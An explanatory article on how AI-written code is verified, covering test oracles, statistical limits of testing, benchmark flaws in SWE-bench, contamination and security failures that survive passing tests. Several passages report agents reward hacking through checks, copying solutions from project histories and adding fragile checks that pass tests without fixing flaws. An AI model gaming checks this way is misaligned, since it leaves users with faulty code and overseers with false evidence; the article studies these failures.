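# Automated verification of AI-generated solutions: independent testing, reusable verified parts and the limits of automated audit

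## What it means to verify a solution that an AI wrote

Verifying a program means gathering evidence that it does what its user needs. For most of the history of software, programmers relied on running the program on some inputs and looking at the outputs, and on having a colleague read the code before it went into use. Michael Fagan of IBM turned the reading into a formal procedure in 1976. Most teams today follow a lighter version, in which a developer submits a proposed change (a pull request) and another developer approves it before it merges into the shared code.

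AI systems have made it harder to check code by reading it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

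*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026, while the AI-authored share of pull requests rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. The proportion of merged changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. The paper treats these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because neither measure counts outages, undiscovered defects or code that later proves hard to maintain.

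People still look at most AI-written code, but not always closely. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. In the survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

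Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further, proposing to drop mandatory human review for routine changes and have an independent AI agent do the reviewing. He argues that a human reading a few hundred lines of plausible code approves it because it looks right and the tests pass, so the reassurance is false, and that the review queue grows as writing code gets faster. He concedes that a model may overlook in review the same kind of flaw it tends to introduce when writing. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, similarly asks what independent evidence is left if one model writes a change and another approves it. Bhati doesn't think a human should read every line, since that would limit the machines' output to human reading speed. Under either approach, automatic checks replace some of the scrutiny that human readers used to provide, so it matters a good deal how strong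 the evidence from a passed check is.

### One small program and one weak test

Suppose a user asks an AI system for a program that returns the largest number in a list, and gets this, in the programming language Python:

```
def largest(xs):
    return xs[-1]
```

A program meant to return the largest number in a list instead returns the last element, `xs[-1]`. A tester runs it on [1, 2, 3], expects 3, gets 3 and records a pass. The test misses the fault because the tester happened to type the list in ascending order. On [3, 1, 2] the program would return 2. Four of the six possible orderings of those three numbers would have exposed the fault.

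The program is the *solution*, which the AI produced and someone now has to check. A solution can also be a patch to an existing program, a mathematical proof or a trained model. The *requirement* is what the user wants the solution to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *specification* is a written statement of the requirement, precise enough to check a solution against. For this program, the specification might require that, given any non-empty list of numbers, it return a number that occurs in the list and that no other number in the list exceeds. The second condition is needed because the last element always occurs in the list, so the faulty program would satisfy the first condition alone.

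*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on testing with language models, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, its output, and the *test oracle*, which decides whether that output is correct. The first three are usually easy to set up. For the input [1, 2, 3], the oracle was the tester's own knowledge that 3 is the largest. It could also have been a *reference implementation*, an existing program that people already trust, such as Python's built-in `max`. Or the tester could have checked each output against the two halves of the specification, without working out the right answer beforehand.

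A *false accept* occurs when a check passes a faulty solution, as the [1, 2, 3] test did. A *false reject* occurs when a check fails a correct one. One wrong expected output can cause both. Suppose the tester adds the list [3, 1, 2] but gets the expected output by running the faulty program and copying its answer, 2. The faulty program then passes this test too, while a correct program fails it by returning 3. False rejects are common enough to distort the scores of AI systems. An OpenAI audit that Bhati cites examined 138 benchmark tasks that a leading model had not reliably solved, and found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them.

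An empty list has no largest number, so the program might stop with an error, return a special value meaning "nothing", or return zero. Each of these could suit some users. The specification above covers only non-empty lists, but the user may still have a preference. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) makes the general point that software engineering is partly a social process, so one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. A tester who decides to require an error message without asking the user will reject good programs that return "nothing".

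### When checking is easier than solving

Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a minute on paper and gives 8,051. Finding the two factors of 8,051 requires a search. Someone who tries dividing by the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) succeeds only at the twenty-third, and as the numbers get longer, this search grows far faster than the work of multiplying. So a person who could not have found the factors can still check them, without knowing who found them or how. The two factors are a *certificate*, evidence that comes with a solution and that others can check without trusting whoever made it. Certificates are attractive when the solver is an AI system that is faster or more capable than the people who check its work.

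For many tasks, checking an answer is not much easier than finding it. Finding the largest number in a list means looking at every element, and so does confirming that a proposed answer is the largest. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed route through forty towns, but showing that no shorter route exists may take as much searching as finding the route did.

Checking a program is harder still than checking one of its answers, because the program has to be right on inputs that nobody has tried. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, describes an approach similar to the factoring example, in which whoever supplies the program also supplies a proof that it meets its specification.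 The checker then only has to follow the proof mechanically, but somebody must find the proof first. The paper acknowledges that some correct programs may lack a proof within the chosen logic or the available search budget, so the absence of a proof does not show that a program is wrong.

Some of what people want from a solution has no clear-cut check. According to Anthropic, good code works and is also clear enough for another engineer to understand and build on. Tests can go a long way towards showing whether code works, but no calculation can settle whether another engineer will understand it.

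### Testing, proof, audit and certification

People call a program "verified" after checking it in quite different ways. In *testing*, somebody runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with those an oracle says are correct. The tester is responsible for the choice of inputs and for the expected outputs. A pass is direct evidence that the program works on those inputs and, at best, indirect evidence that it works on others.

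A *proof* concerns the program's text rather than a sample of its behaviour, and covers every input that the specification covers. If the proof is *machine-checked*, a small program has verified each step, so nobody needs to trust the person or AI system that wrote it. Anyone relying on the proof still needs to trust the checker, the specification and the assumptions about the machine that will run the program. These make up the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the proof to guarantee what it appears to guarantee. The people who wrote and chose these parts are responsible for them.

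In an *audit*, someone other than the maker examines the solution or the process behind it. An auditor of the largest-number program might find the fault by reading its single line. She might also ask who wrote the test, why its only list was in ascending order and who decided what happens with an empty list. She is responsible for examining carefully and reporting honestly, but not for the program itself.

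*Certification* is a statement by an accountable body that a solution meets a stated standard. The body may base the statement on tests, proofs, audits or all three. Certification adds a named party who must answer for the statement if it is wrong. Even Monperrus, who wants agents to approve most changes, keeps human approval for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable.

Confusing these activities leads to bad inferences. For example, a high score on a coding benchmark comes from testing, and Bhati warns against reading it as a certificate that a system's code is ready for release. A benchmark usually begins with a well-formed task and ends when a hidden set of tests passes. Companies also have to deal with incomplete requirements beforehand and with security review, deployment and maintenance afterward. According to Bhati, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer,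 Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that, among more than 100,000 developers, autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in the production chain.

### From "it passed" to "it is fit to use"

Anyone who puts a program into use because it passed a check is relying on an argument, usually without spelling it out. It has four premises:

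1. What the check examines is what the user requires.
2. The check would reject a solution that fails the requirement.
3. The solution's author neither shares the checker's blind spots nor can influence the verdict.
4. What the checker examined is what people then use, under the conditions that the check assumed.

The first premise can fail even when the program is flawless. A user who keeps a list of daily gains and losses might ask for "the largest number" when she wants the biggest movement. For the list [−90, 40], a correct program returns 40, but she needed −90. The program would still pass every test based on the written specification, and any proof would show that it meets that specification.

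The second premise fails for the last-element program and its [1, 2, 3] test. The tester understood the requirement and expected the right answer, but chose an input for which a wrong program and a correct one return the same result.

*TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system that AI wrote and built with a compiler that AI also wrote. One of the tests kept passing while a multiplication instruction was broken. The test stored values in an array and read them back using the same wrong formula for their positions, so the two errors cancelled out. The paper rates a false pass as the most dangerous result a check can give, because the agent trusts it and carries on. The AI that wrote the solution can also influence the verdict directly. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a study of long coding tasks in which 13.8% of attempts showed reward hacking, where an agent finds a shortcut through the check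 instead of doing the work. An *independent test* is therefore one whose errors the author does not share and whose verdict the author cannot influence. Both conditions are necessary, because a second model that nobody can tamper with may still miss the same errors as the first.

The fourth premise concerns what happens after the check. Suppose a correct program finds the largest number in a list by starting with the first element and replacing it whenever a bigger one turns up. It passes every test on ordinary numbers. Then an engineer connects it to a sensor that sometimes reports "not a number", the value computers use for an undefined result. Every "is this bigger?" comparison with that value comes out false, so if it is first in the list, nothing replaces it, and the program returns "not a number" however many good readings follow. The check was sound for the inputs it covered. The premise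 also fails, more simply, when someone edits the program after the check and ships the edited version.

If any one premise fails, passing the tests is no longer a good reason to think the program works, though it may still work. If each of the four premises has a 90% chance of being true, and they are independent, all four will hold only about two times in three. Strengthening one premise also doesn't make up for neglecting another. Testing a million more lists in random order would strongly support the second premise, but the user who needed −90 would still get 40.

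## How much a finite number of tests can show

Passing more tests strengthens the second premise, that the check would reject a faulty solution. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on some fraction p of the inputs it will receive in use. If a tester draws n of those inputs at random, the program has a 1 − p chance of passing each test and a (1 − p)^n chance of passing them all. If p is 1% and n is 10, the chance of passing them all is about 90%, so ten passes are poor evidence against a failure rate of 1%.

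To bound the failure rate p after n passes and no failures, the tester finds the value of p at which that result would have only a small chance of occurring. If she chooses 5%, she solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. She can then be 95% confident that the program fails on less than 3/n of the inputs it will meet.

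With 300 tests the bound is 1%, and with 3 million it is one in a million. Lowering the bound tenfold always takes ten times as many tests. One in a million may still be too high, since a service that answers a billion requests a day could get nearly a thousand wrong daily without contradicting the test result.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. Among programs with a failure rate above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty would pass all n random tests. The 95% is not the probability that this particular program is good, which also depends on how good such programs tend to be before testing.

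### Two conditions behind the bound

The tester has to draw the inputs at random from real use. The program that returns the last element of a list instead of the largest would pass 300 tests if she used [1, 2, 3] every time. If she shuffled the three numbers before each test, it would pass about one test in three, and its chance of passing ten in a row would be one in 59,049.

However, the user's lists may not resemble shuffled ones. This program will never fail for a user whose lists are running totals that only grow, but it will fail constantly for one whose lists are daily temperatures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to test in one environment and predict reliability in another. For a new program there is often no record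 of real use to draw from, so the tester has to guess what the inputs will be.

The bound also doesn't hold if someone chose the program because it passed these same tests. AI systems make this easy to do by accident. Suppose a system writes 1,000 candidate programs, each of which fails on 2% of inputs, and a script runs them all on the same 300 tests. Any one candidate has about a 1 in 430 chance of passing every test, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 90%. If one does, the script selects a program that fails on 2% of inputs, even though passing all 300 tests would normally support a bound of 1%.

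If the system wrote all the candidates without access to the tests, the tester can correct for the number tried. For k candidates, she replaces 0.05 with 0.05/k, and the bound becomes ln(20k)/n, which is 3.3% for 1,000 candidates and 300 tests. No such correction works once the system uses the failed tests to edit its program, because a program could store the 300 expected answers. The cleanest remedy is to draw fresh tests after choosing the program and use them only once.

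*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied what happens when a model generates code repeatedly until it passes the tests. If 10% of a model's attempts are correct and another 5% are faulty but pass anyway, a third of the accepted programs are faulty, however many attempts the model makes. On two collections of small programming tasks, weaker models tended to produce more of these false accepts, so even with unlimited retries a weak model could not match the accuracy of a sufficiently strong model's first attempt. When false accepts carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

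### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Some software must fail far less often than once in a million uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

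Removing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model to data from an earlier experiment and calculated that one program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. The last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

One exception is a system that receives one input a day but that testers can run in a tenth of a second. It needs only about 1.3 years of testing for the same target. But a flight-control system takes ten or more inputs a second, and its designers cannot do much to reduce that rate.

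Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. In their model, an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for t hours without failure should expect an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. Supporting a claim that a program typically runs for a billion hours before failing therefore takes a billion hours of running without failure. An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the tests. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

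Even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so a target like that is not absurdly strict.

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. Returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that testers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests, but the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody is willing to pay for.

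### Looking for failures instead of sampling

Random sampling lets the tester put a bound on the failure rate, but it finds rare faults slowly. Most practical methods instead look for gaps in the tests or for inputs likely to cause trouble, and they usually find more faults for the same effort. If they find none, however, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the inputs were not drawn at random from real use.

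*Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that ran during the tests. It is most informative when it is low, because a test cannot expose a fault in a line that never ran. *DeepDiff* (2026), a paper on checking security patches, warns that developers' tests may not reach the code that a patch changed, or may reach it without checking the behaviour it affects. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are adequate. The body of the last-element program is a single line, so the test on [1, 2, 3] covers all of it but still misses the fault. Coverage also cannot reveal missing code, such as a check for empty lists that the programmer forgot to write, because it counts only lines that exist.

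*Mutation testing* examines the tests themselves. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If a changed copy passes, the tests may be too weak to detect that change. Take a correct version of the program:

```
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

If the tool replaces `x > best` with `True`, this program returns the last element. The altered copy still passes the test on [1, 2, 3], so the tester learns that she needs a list whose largest number is not at the end. But if she had started from the faulty program, `return xs[-1]`, the tool might change −1 to −2, 0 or 1, and her test would catch all three changes. She would get a perfect score with the original fault still in place. Some changes are also harmless, such as replacing `>` with `>=` in the first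 program, and somebody has to spend time recognising them.

In *property-based testing*, the tester writes a rule that every output must obey, and a tool generates random inputs to look for an output that breaks it. The rule for this program could be its specification: the result occurs in the list and nothing in the list exceeds it. Random lists would expose the last-element program almost at once, and many tools then shrink the failing list to something as short as [1, 0]. The method can miss faults that the rule permits. If the only rule for a sorting program is that its output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The method also misses faults that appear only on inputs the tool never generates. A tool that makes lists of up to 100 elements will not find a fault that first appears at 65,536 elements.

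*Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of generated or corrupted inputs and usually checks for crashes. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and vary them further. A fuzzer would soon find that the last-element program crashes on an empty list, but it would miss the wrong answer on [3, 1, 2], because returning 2 is not a crash. Fuzzing also has difficulty with rare conditions. If a fault appears only when an eight-byte field holds one particular value, a random guess hits it about once in 18 billion billion tries. Some fuzzers do better by inspecting the comparisons inside the program, but attempts at proof have still found faults that fuzzing missed.

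### Faulty programs that passed official contest tests

Programming contests are a good place to measure what a carefully built set of tests misses, because the problem statements are precise and many problems have exactly one right output for each input. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, chose 106 such problems from the contest site AtCoder. They collected 20,375 human-written C++ submissions, up to 200 per problem, all of which had passed the official tests.

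The researchers then gave a coding agent each problem statement and one accepted human solution. The agent could not see the official tests or the submissions under audit, so it had to write inputs that might break any subtly wrong program. It could keep up to 50 inputs per problem. The researchers ran the submissions on these inputs and looked for crashes and unexpected outputs.

An unexpected output does not prove that the submission is wrong, because the expected output might be wrong or the input might break the problem's rules. The researchers took the majority output of eight accepted human solutions as the expected output and used slow but simple brute-force programs to settle disputed cases. A language model wrote a separate checking program from the problem statement alone, and this program had to confirm that each failing input was legal. The researchers also re-ran each failure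 on a fixed machine.

With the first agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, this left 729 repeatable failures. A vote among a larger pool of accepted submissions overturned 125 of them, including 123 from a single problem where the eight chosen solutions disagreed with the majority. Another 15 were harmless rounding differences. That left 589 faulty submissions, or 2.9% of the sample. Finally, the researchers checked the wrong answers with newly written solvers and analysed the crashes separately, and neither step overturned a finding.

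Some of the inputs that exposed these faults are tiny. One accepted program, meant to find the length of a repeated stretch of text, returned 0 for "aa" instead of 1. Another failed when the input was just the number 3.

Xie and colleagues repeated the audit with four other agents, each of which found between 514 and 597 faulty submissions. Together the five agents found 906, or 4.4% of the sample. A person reviewed 203 of those findings, and none turned out to be mistaken.

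The sample probably contains more faulty programs than the researchers counted. The other four agents added 317 submissions that Codex had not found, so a sixth might well add more. The researchers also ignored programs whose only fault was being too slow. They discarded 1,094 submissions for which the agents' only failing inputs were illegal, without searching for a legal input that would also make the program fail. The counts don't give a rate for AtCoder as a whole, because the sample covers only 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to these problems, and they don't measure how often each faulty program would fail in use.

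The official tests still did well on submissions already known to be wrong. They caught 93.6%, slightly more than any agent's tests, which caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. The same number of random inputs caught 82.7%. In a separate experiment on 24 problems, random inputs did well at first and then levelled off. From the sixth input onward, each new random input caught another 0.4% of the faulty programs on average, while each new input from an agent caught another 2.6%.

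People wrote the AtCoder submissions, but the same paper also reports a smaller result for AI-written code. Models made 1,964 attempts at 41 recent problems from Codeforces, another contest site, and 596 of the resulting programs passed all the public sample tests. At least 63 of those, more than one in ten, had faults in their logic.

In 2023, EvalPlus added large numbers of generated tests to HumanEval, a popular set of small Python tasks. Many AI-written programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

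The results are less clear for patches to real software. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an audit of 877 AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Running all the developers' available tests showed that 68 of the patches were wrong. Generated tests that compared each patch with the developers' own fix flagged 260, of which 215 had passed the developers' tests. A flagged patch may still be correct, since its output can differ from that of the developers' fix without being wrong. Reviewers examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

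### Vulnerabilities that survive passing tests

The 3/n bound gives little assurance against an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately and needs to find only one that works. If one input in a billion billion lets an intruder in, random tests will almost certainly miss it.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. Six leading coding agents passed the hidden functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that also withstood the hidden attacks on only 25.1%.

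These numbers don't describe ordinary software, because the researchers chose projects with known vulnerabilities and favoured difficult ones. They also accepted a set of functional tests only if the original vulnerable code passed it, so those tests could not have caught the original flaw. The benchmark is better evidence of how often agents write insecure code where security matters, and of how little passing functional tests shows about the security of that code.

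In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a component that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a problem with corrupt archives and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it read the uploads with a function that lets a file specify which kinds of objects the program creates. Two other agents used the restricted version of that function and passed every test.

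When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, scores rose to between 38% and 46% for three of the four models they retested and barely changed for the fourth. The agents still did very badly when safety depended on an unstated policy, such as which data to withhold from a reply.

Writing code to pass a set of tests can even make it less secure. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes web-server code by the model MiniMax-2.5. When the model had no tests, 25% of attacks on its code succeeded. When it had tests, its code passed all the functional ones, but 42% of attacks succeeded. In a third setup the figure was 25% again, so the result shows a risk but doesn't establish a general rule.

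Tests of security patches have a related weakness, because the natural test is to repeat the attack that prompted the patch. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports 170 confirmed cases in 1,030 runs where AI-written code passed the functional checks but was still vulnerable, though the model used was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and fairly weak. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used one AI agent to patch a known vulnerability and another to attack the patched program. Across 101 vulnerabilities, the attacker found a new way to exploit the same weakness in 41% of runs, after the patch had blocked the first attack.

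Human developers make the same mistake. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe plexus-utils, a software library that unpacks archives into a chosen folder. A malicious archive could write files outside that folder, so in 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path began with the folder's path. That stopped the reported attack, but a path in a different folder can also pass the check, as `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` does when the chosen folder is `/tmp/x/target`. The developers fixed this in 2025 by requiring a separator after the folder's name.

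## Where the tester gets the right answer

A tester who runs a program on millions of inputs learns very little unless she can tell a right output from a wrong one. If the program finds the largest number in a short list, she can see the answer herself. For many other programs she has no reliable way to tell, which is called the *oracle problem* (an oracle is the source of the expected answers). This problem matters for the first premise, that the check examines what the user requires, because a test can only compare outputs with the answers its oracle gives.

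In *Testing code when you don't know the right answer*, Leth (2026) describes an engine he wrote for a food-journal app. It reads a person's record of meals and symptoms and lists the foods that might be causing the symptoms. Neither Leth nor the person keeping the journal knows which foods are to blame. The usual advice, to approve the program's current output and treat any later change as a failure, suits old code whose behaviour people want to keep. With a new program, nobody has established that the output is right, so the test only checks that it stays the same.

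Leth first chose which food would be to blame and then invented a food journal around it, so he knew the right answer before he ran anything. But invented journals contain only the patterns he thought of, and real eating habits may be messier.

### Expected outputs written by people

Most tests of ordinary software contain expected answers that a developer worked out and typed in. This helps when the developer knows about requirements that nobody wrote down, but the work is slow and people make mistakes. Developers also tend to write tests with one solution in mind, and those tests may reject a different solution that is just as good.

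SWE-bench, the benchmark behind many headline claims about AI coding, has suffered badly from this. It pairs bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects with the changes that the projects' developers made to resolve them. An AI system gets the report or request and the code from before the change, and has to write its own patch without seeing the tests. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) uses the term *fail-to-pass* for tests that fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass on both, so a patch that fails one has probably broken something else. A patch must pass every test of both kinds.

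The fail-to-pass tests usually came with the developers' own change, and the developers had no particular reason to make the tests accept other correct solutions.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many unfair tasks remained. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The audit, which Bhati cites, found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

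The tests were too *narrow* in 35.5% of the tasks, enforcing details of the developers' solution that a correct patch need not share. They were too *wide* in 18.8%, checking for functions that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make pylint's diagrams show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A patch that draws correct diagrams using a function with a different name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

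The example of a wide test comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. One of its functions looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. According to the task description, the function misses the answer 0 in some cases, and the AI system has to fix that. However, the developers had fixed two other problems with the function in the same change, and their tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix but still failed the tests.

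The 82 faulty tasks make up 59.4% of the 138 audited, but only 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. o3 usually passed those, so their tests can't be impossible, but some could be too lenient. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, had estimated an error rate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

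If no patch could legitimately pass those 82 tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9% when OpenAI was writing.

### Models that had seen the answers

A model can pass an unfair test if it has already learned what the test requires. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of these tasks came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It had evidently learned this from Django's release notes.

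*Contamination* occurs when test material ends up in a model's training data. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark, changing its approach over 15 turns to draw out memorised details. A separate model judged how much task-specific detail the answers contained, and another check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the worst cases. Each of the three models could reproduce the developers' fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, named the file that one fix had changed and quoted a comment from it word for word. The results don't show how many tasks each model had memorised.

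A memorized fix still fixes the bug, but contamination makes the benchmark score a poor guide to how the model will do on bugs whose fixes weren't in its training data. On tasks with unfair tests, contamination also lets a model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` outscore a model that is better at programming but hasn't memorized it.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which began with an automated filter that flagged 286 of them. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

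The best models' pass rate on those tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes were probably too easy, because the engineers thought the tests for 9.4% of the benchmark checked too little to catch an incomplete fix. Others may have come from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' saved histories.

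OpenAI traces many of the faults to where the tasks came from. Developers wrote the original reports and tests for one another, often in the middle of a long discussion, so anyone given only the report and the code doesn't know what they agreed on. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

Even a fair set of tests covers only part of what a project's developers want from a patch. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It hired four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, from three SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

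Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, the model scored 50%.

After this adjustment, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. Some were clear false accepts because they failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code. With others, the maintainers objected to the quality of the code, which the tests did not measure. For instance, some code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

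The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers normally revise a patch several times. METR expects better instructions would remove many of the objections about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested the newer ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious security vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and introduced no mistaken change in the program's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate, and some patches added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the underlying weakness. The researchers, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, deliberately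 chose complex vulnerabilities, so their results are weak evidence about routine fixes.

METR also looked for unfair tests and found hardly any. Its maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and would have merged a failed patch for only one issue. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit arises because the two measured different things. OpenAI checked whether a test could reject some correct patch, while METR checked whether it had rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be too poor to merge.

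### Another program as the reference

A tester can have another program compute the answers instead of writing down thousands of them herself. In *differential testing*, she runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. She can do this without knowing the right answers in advance, as long as she knows the two programs should agree.

The second program can be much slower than the first, which often makes it easier to write correctly. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) applies this to a fault in a widely used text-search library. The search pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or else just b". In the text "zabb" it should match all four letters, but an older version of the library returned only the "b". Another developer's fuzzer had missed the fault because it had no oracle. matklad recommends writing a slow, obvious version of such an algorithm and comparing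 its results with the fast version's on random inputs. His own fuzzer found the fault and a second one. He admits this is weak evidence for the method, since he knew which fault he was looking for.

The same idea helped AI agents build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C in two weeks in early 2026. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000. It could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites that Carlini tried.

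For much of the project, each agent could work on a different failing test. The kernel was harder, because compiling it is one huge task. Every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. To solve this, Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as the reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the new compiler's share of the files. If it didn't, the script could recompile some of that share with GCC and test again. When each attempt halves the list of suspect files, finding one bad file among 1,000 takes about ten attempts. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and the agents had to search for those pairs separately.

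Carlini reports that the compiler could not handle one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs and relied on GCC for it. Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. The programs the compiler produced ran less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisations switched off. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who led the development of the rival compiler Clang, calls the project a milestone. But he argues that several of the agents' design choices looked like ways to pass tests rather than to handle C in general, and he expects the compiler to do poorly on code outside its test suites.

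Regehr (2026) did a rough test of this. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs for testing compilers. Someone had already found that the new compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. One fault involved unsigned integers, which cannot be negative. In C, negating an unsigned 8 wraps around to 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat the result as −8. Regehr considered such mistakes typical of someone who had not read the language standard closely.

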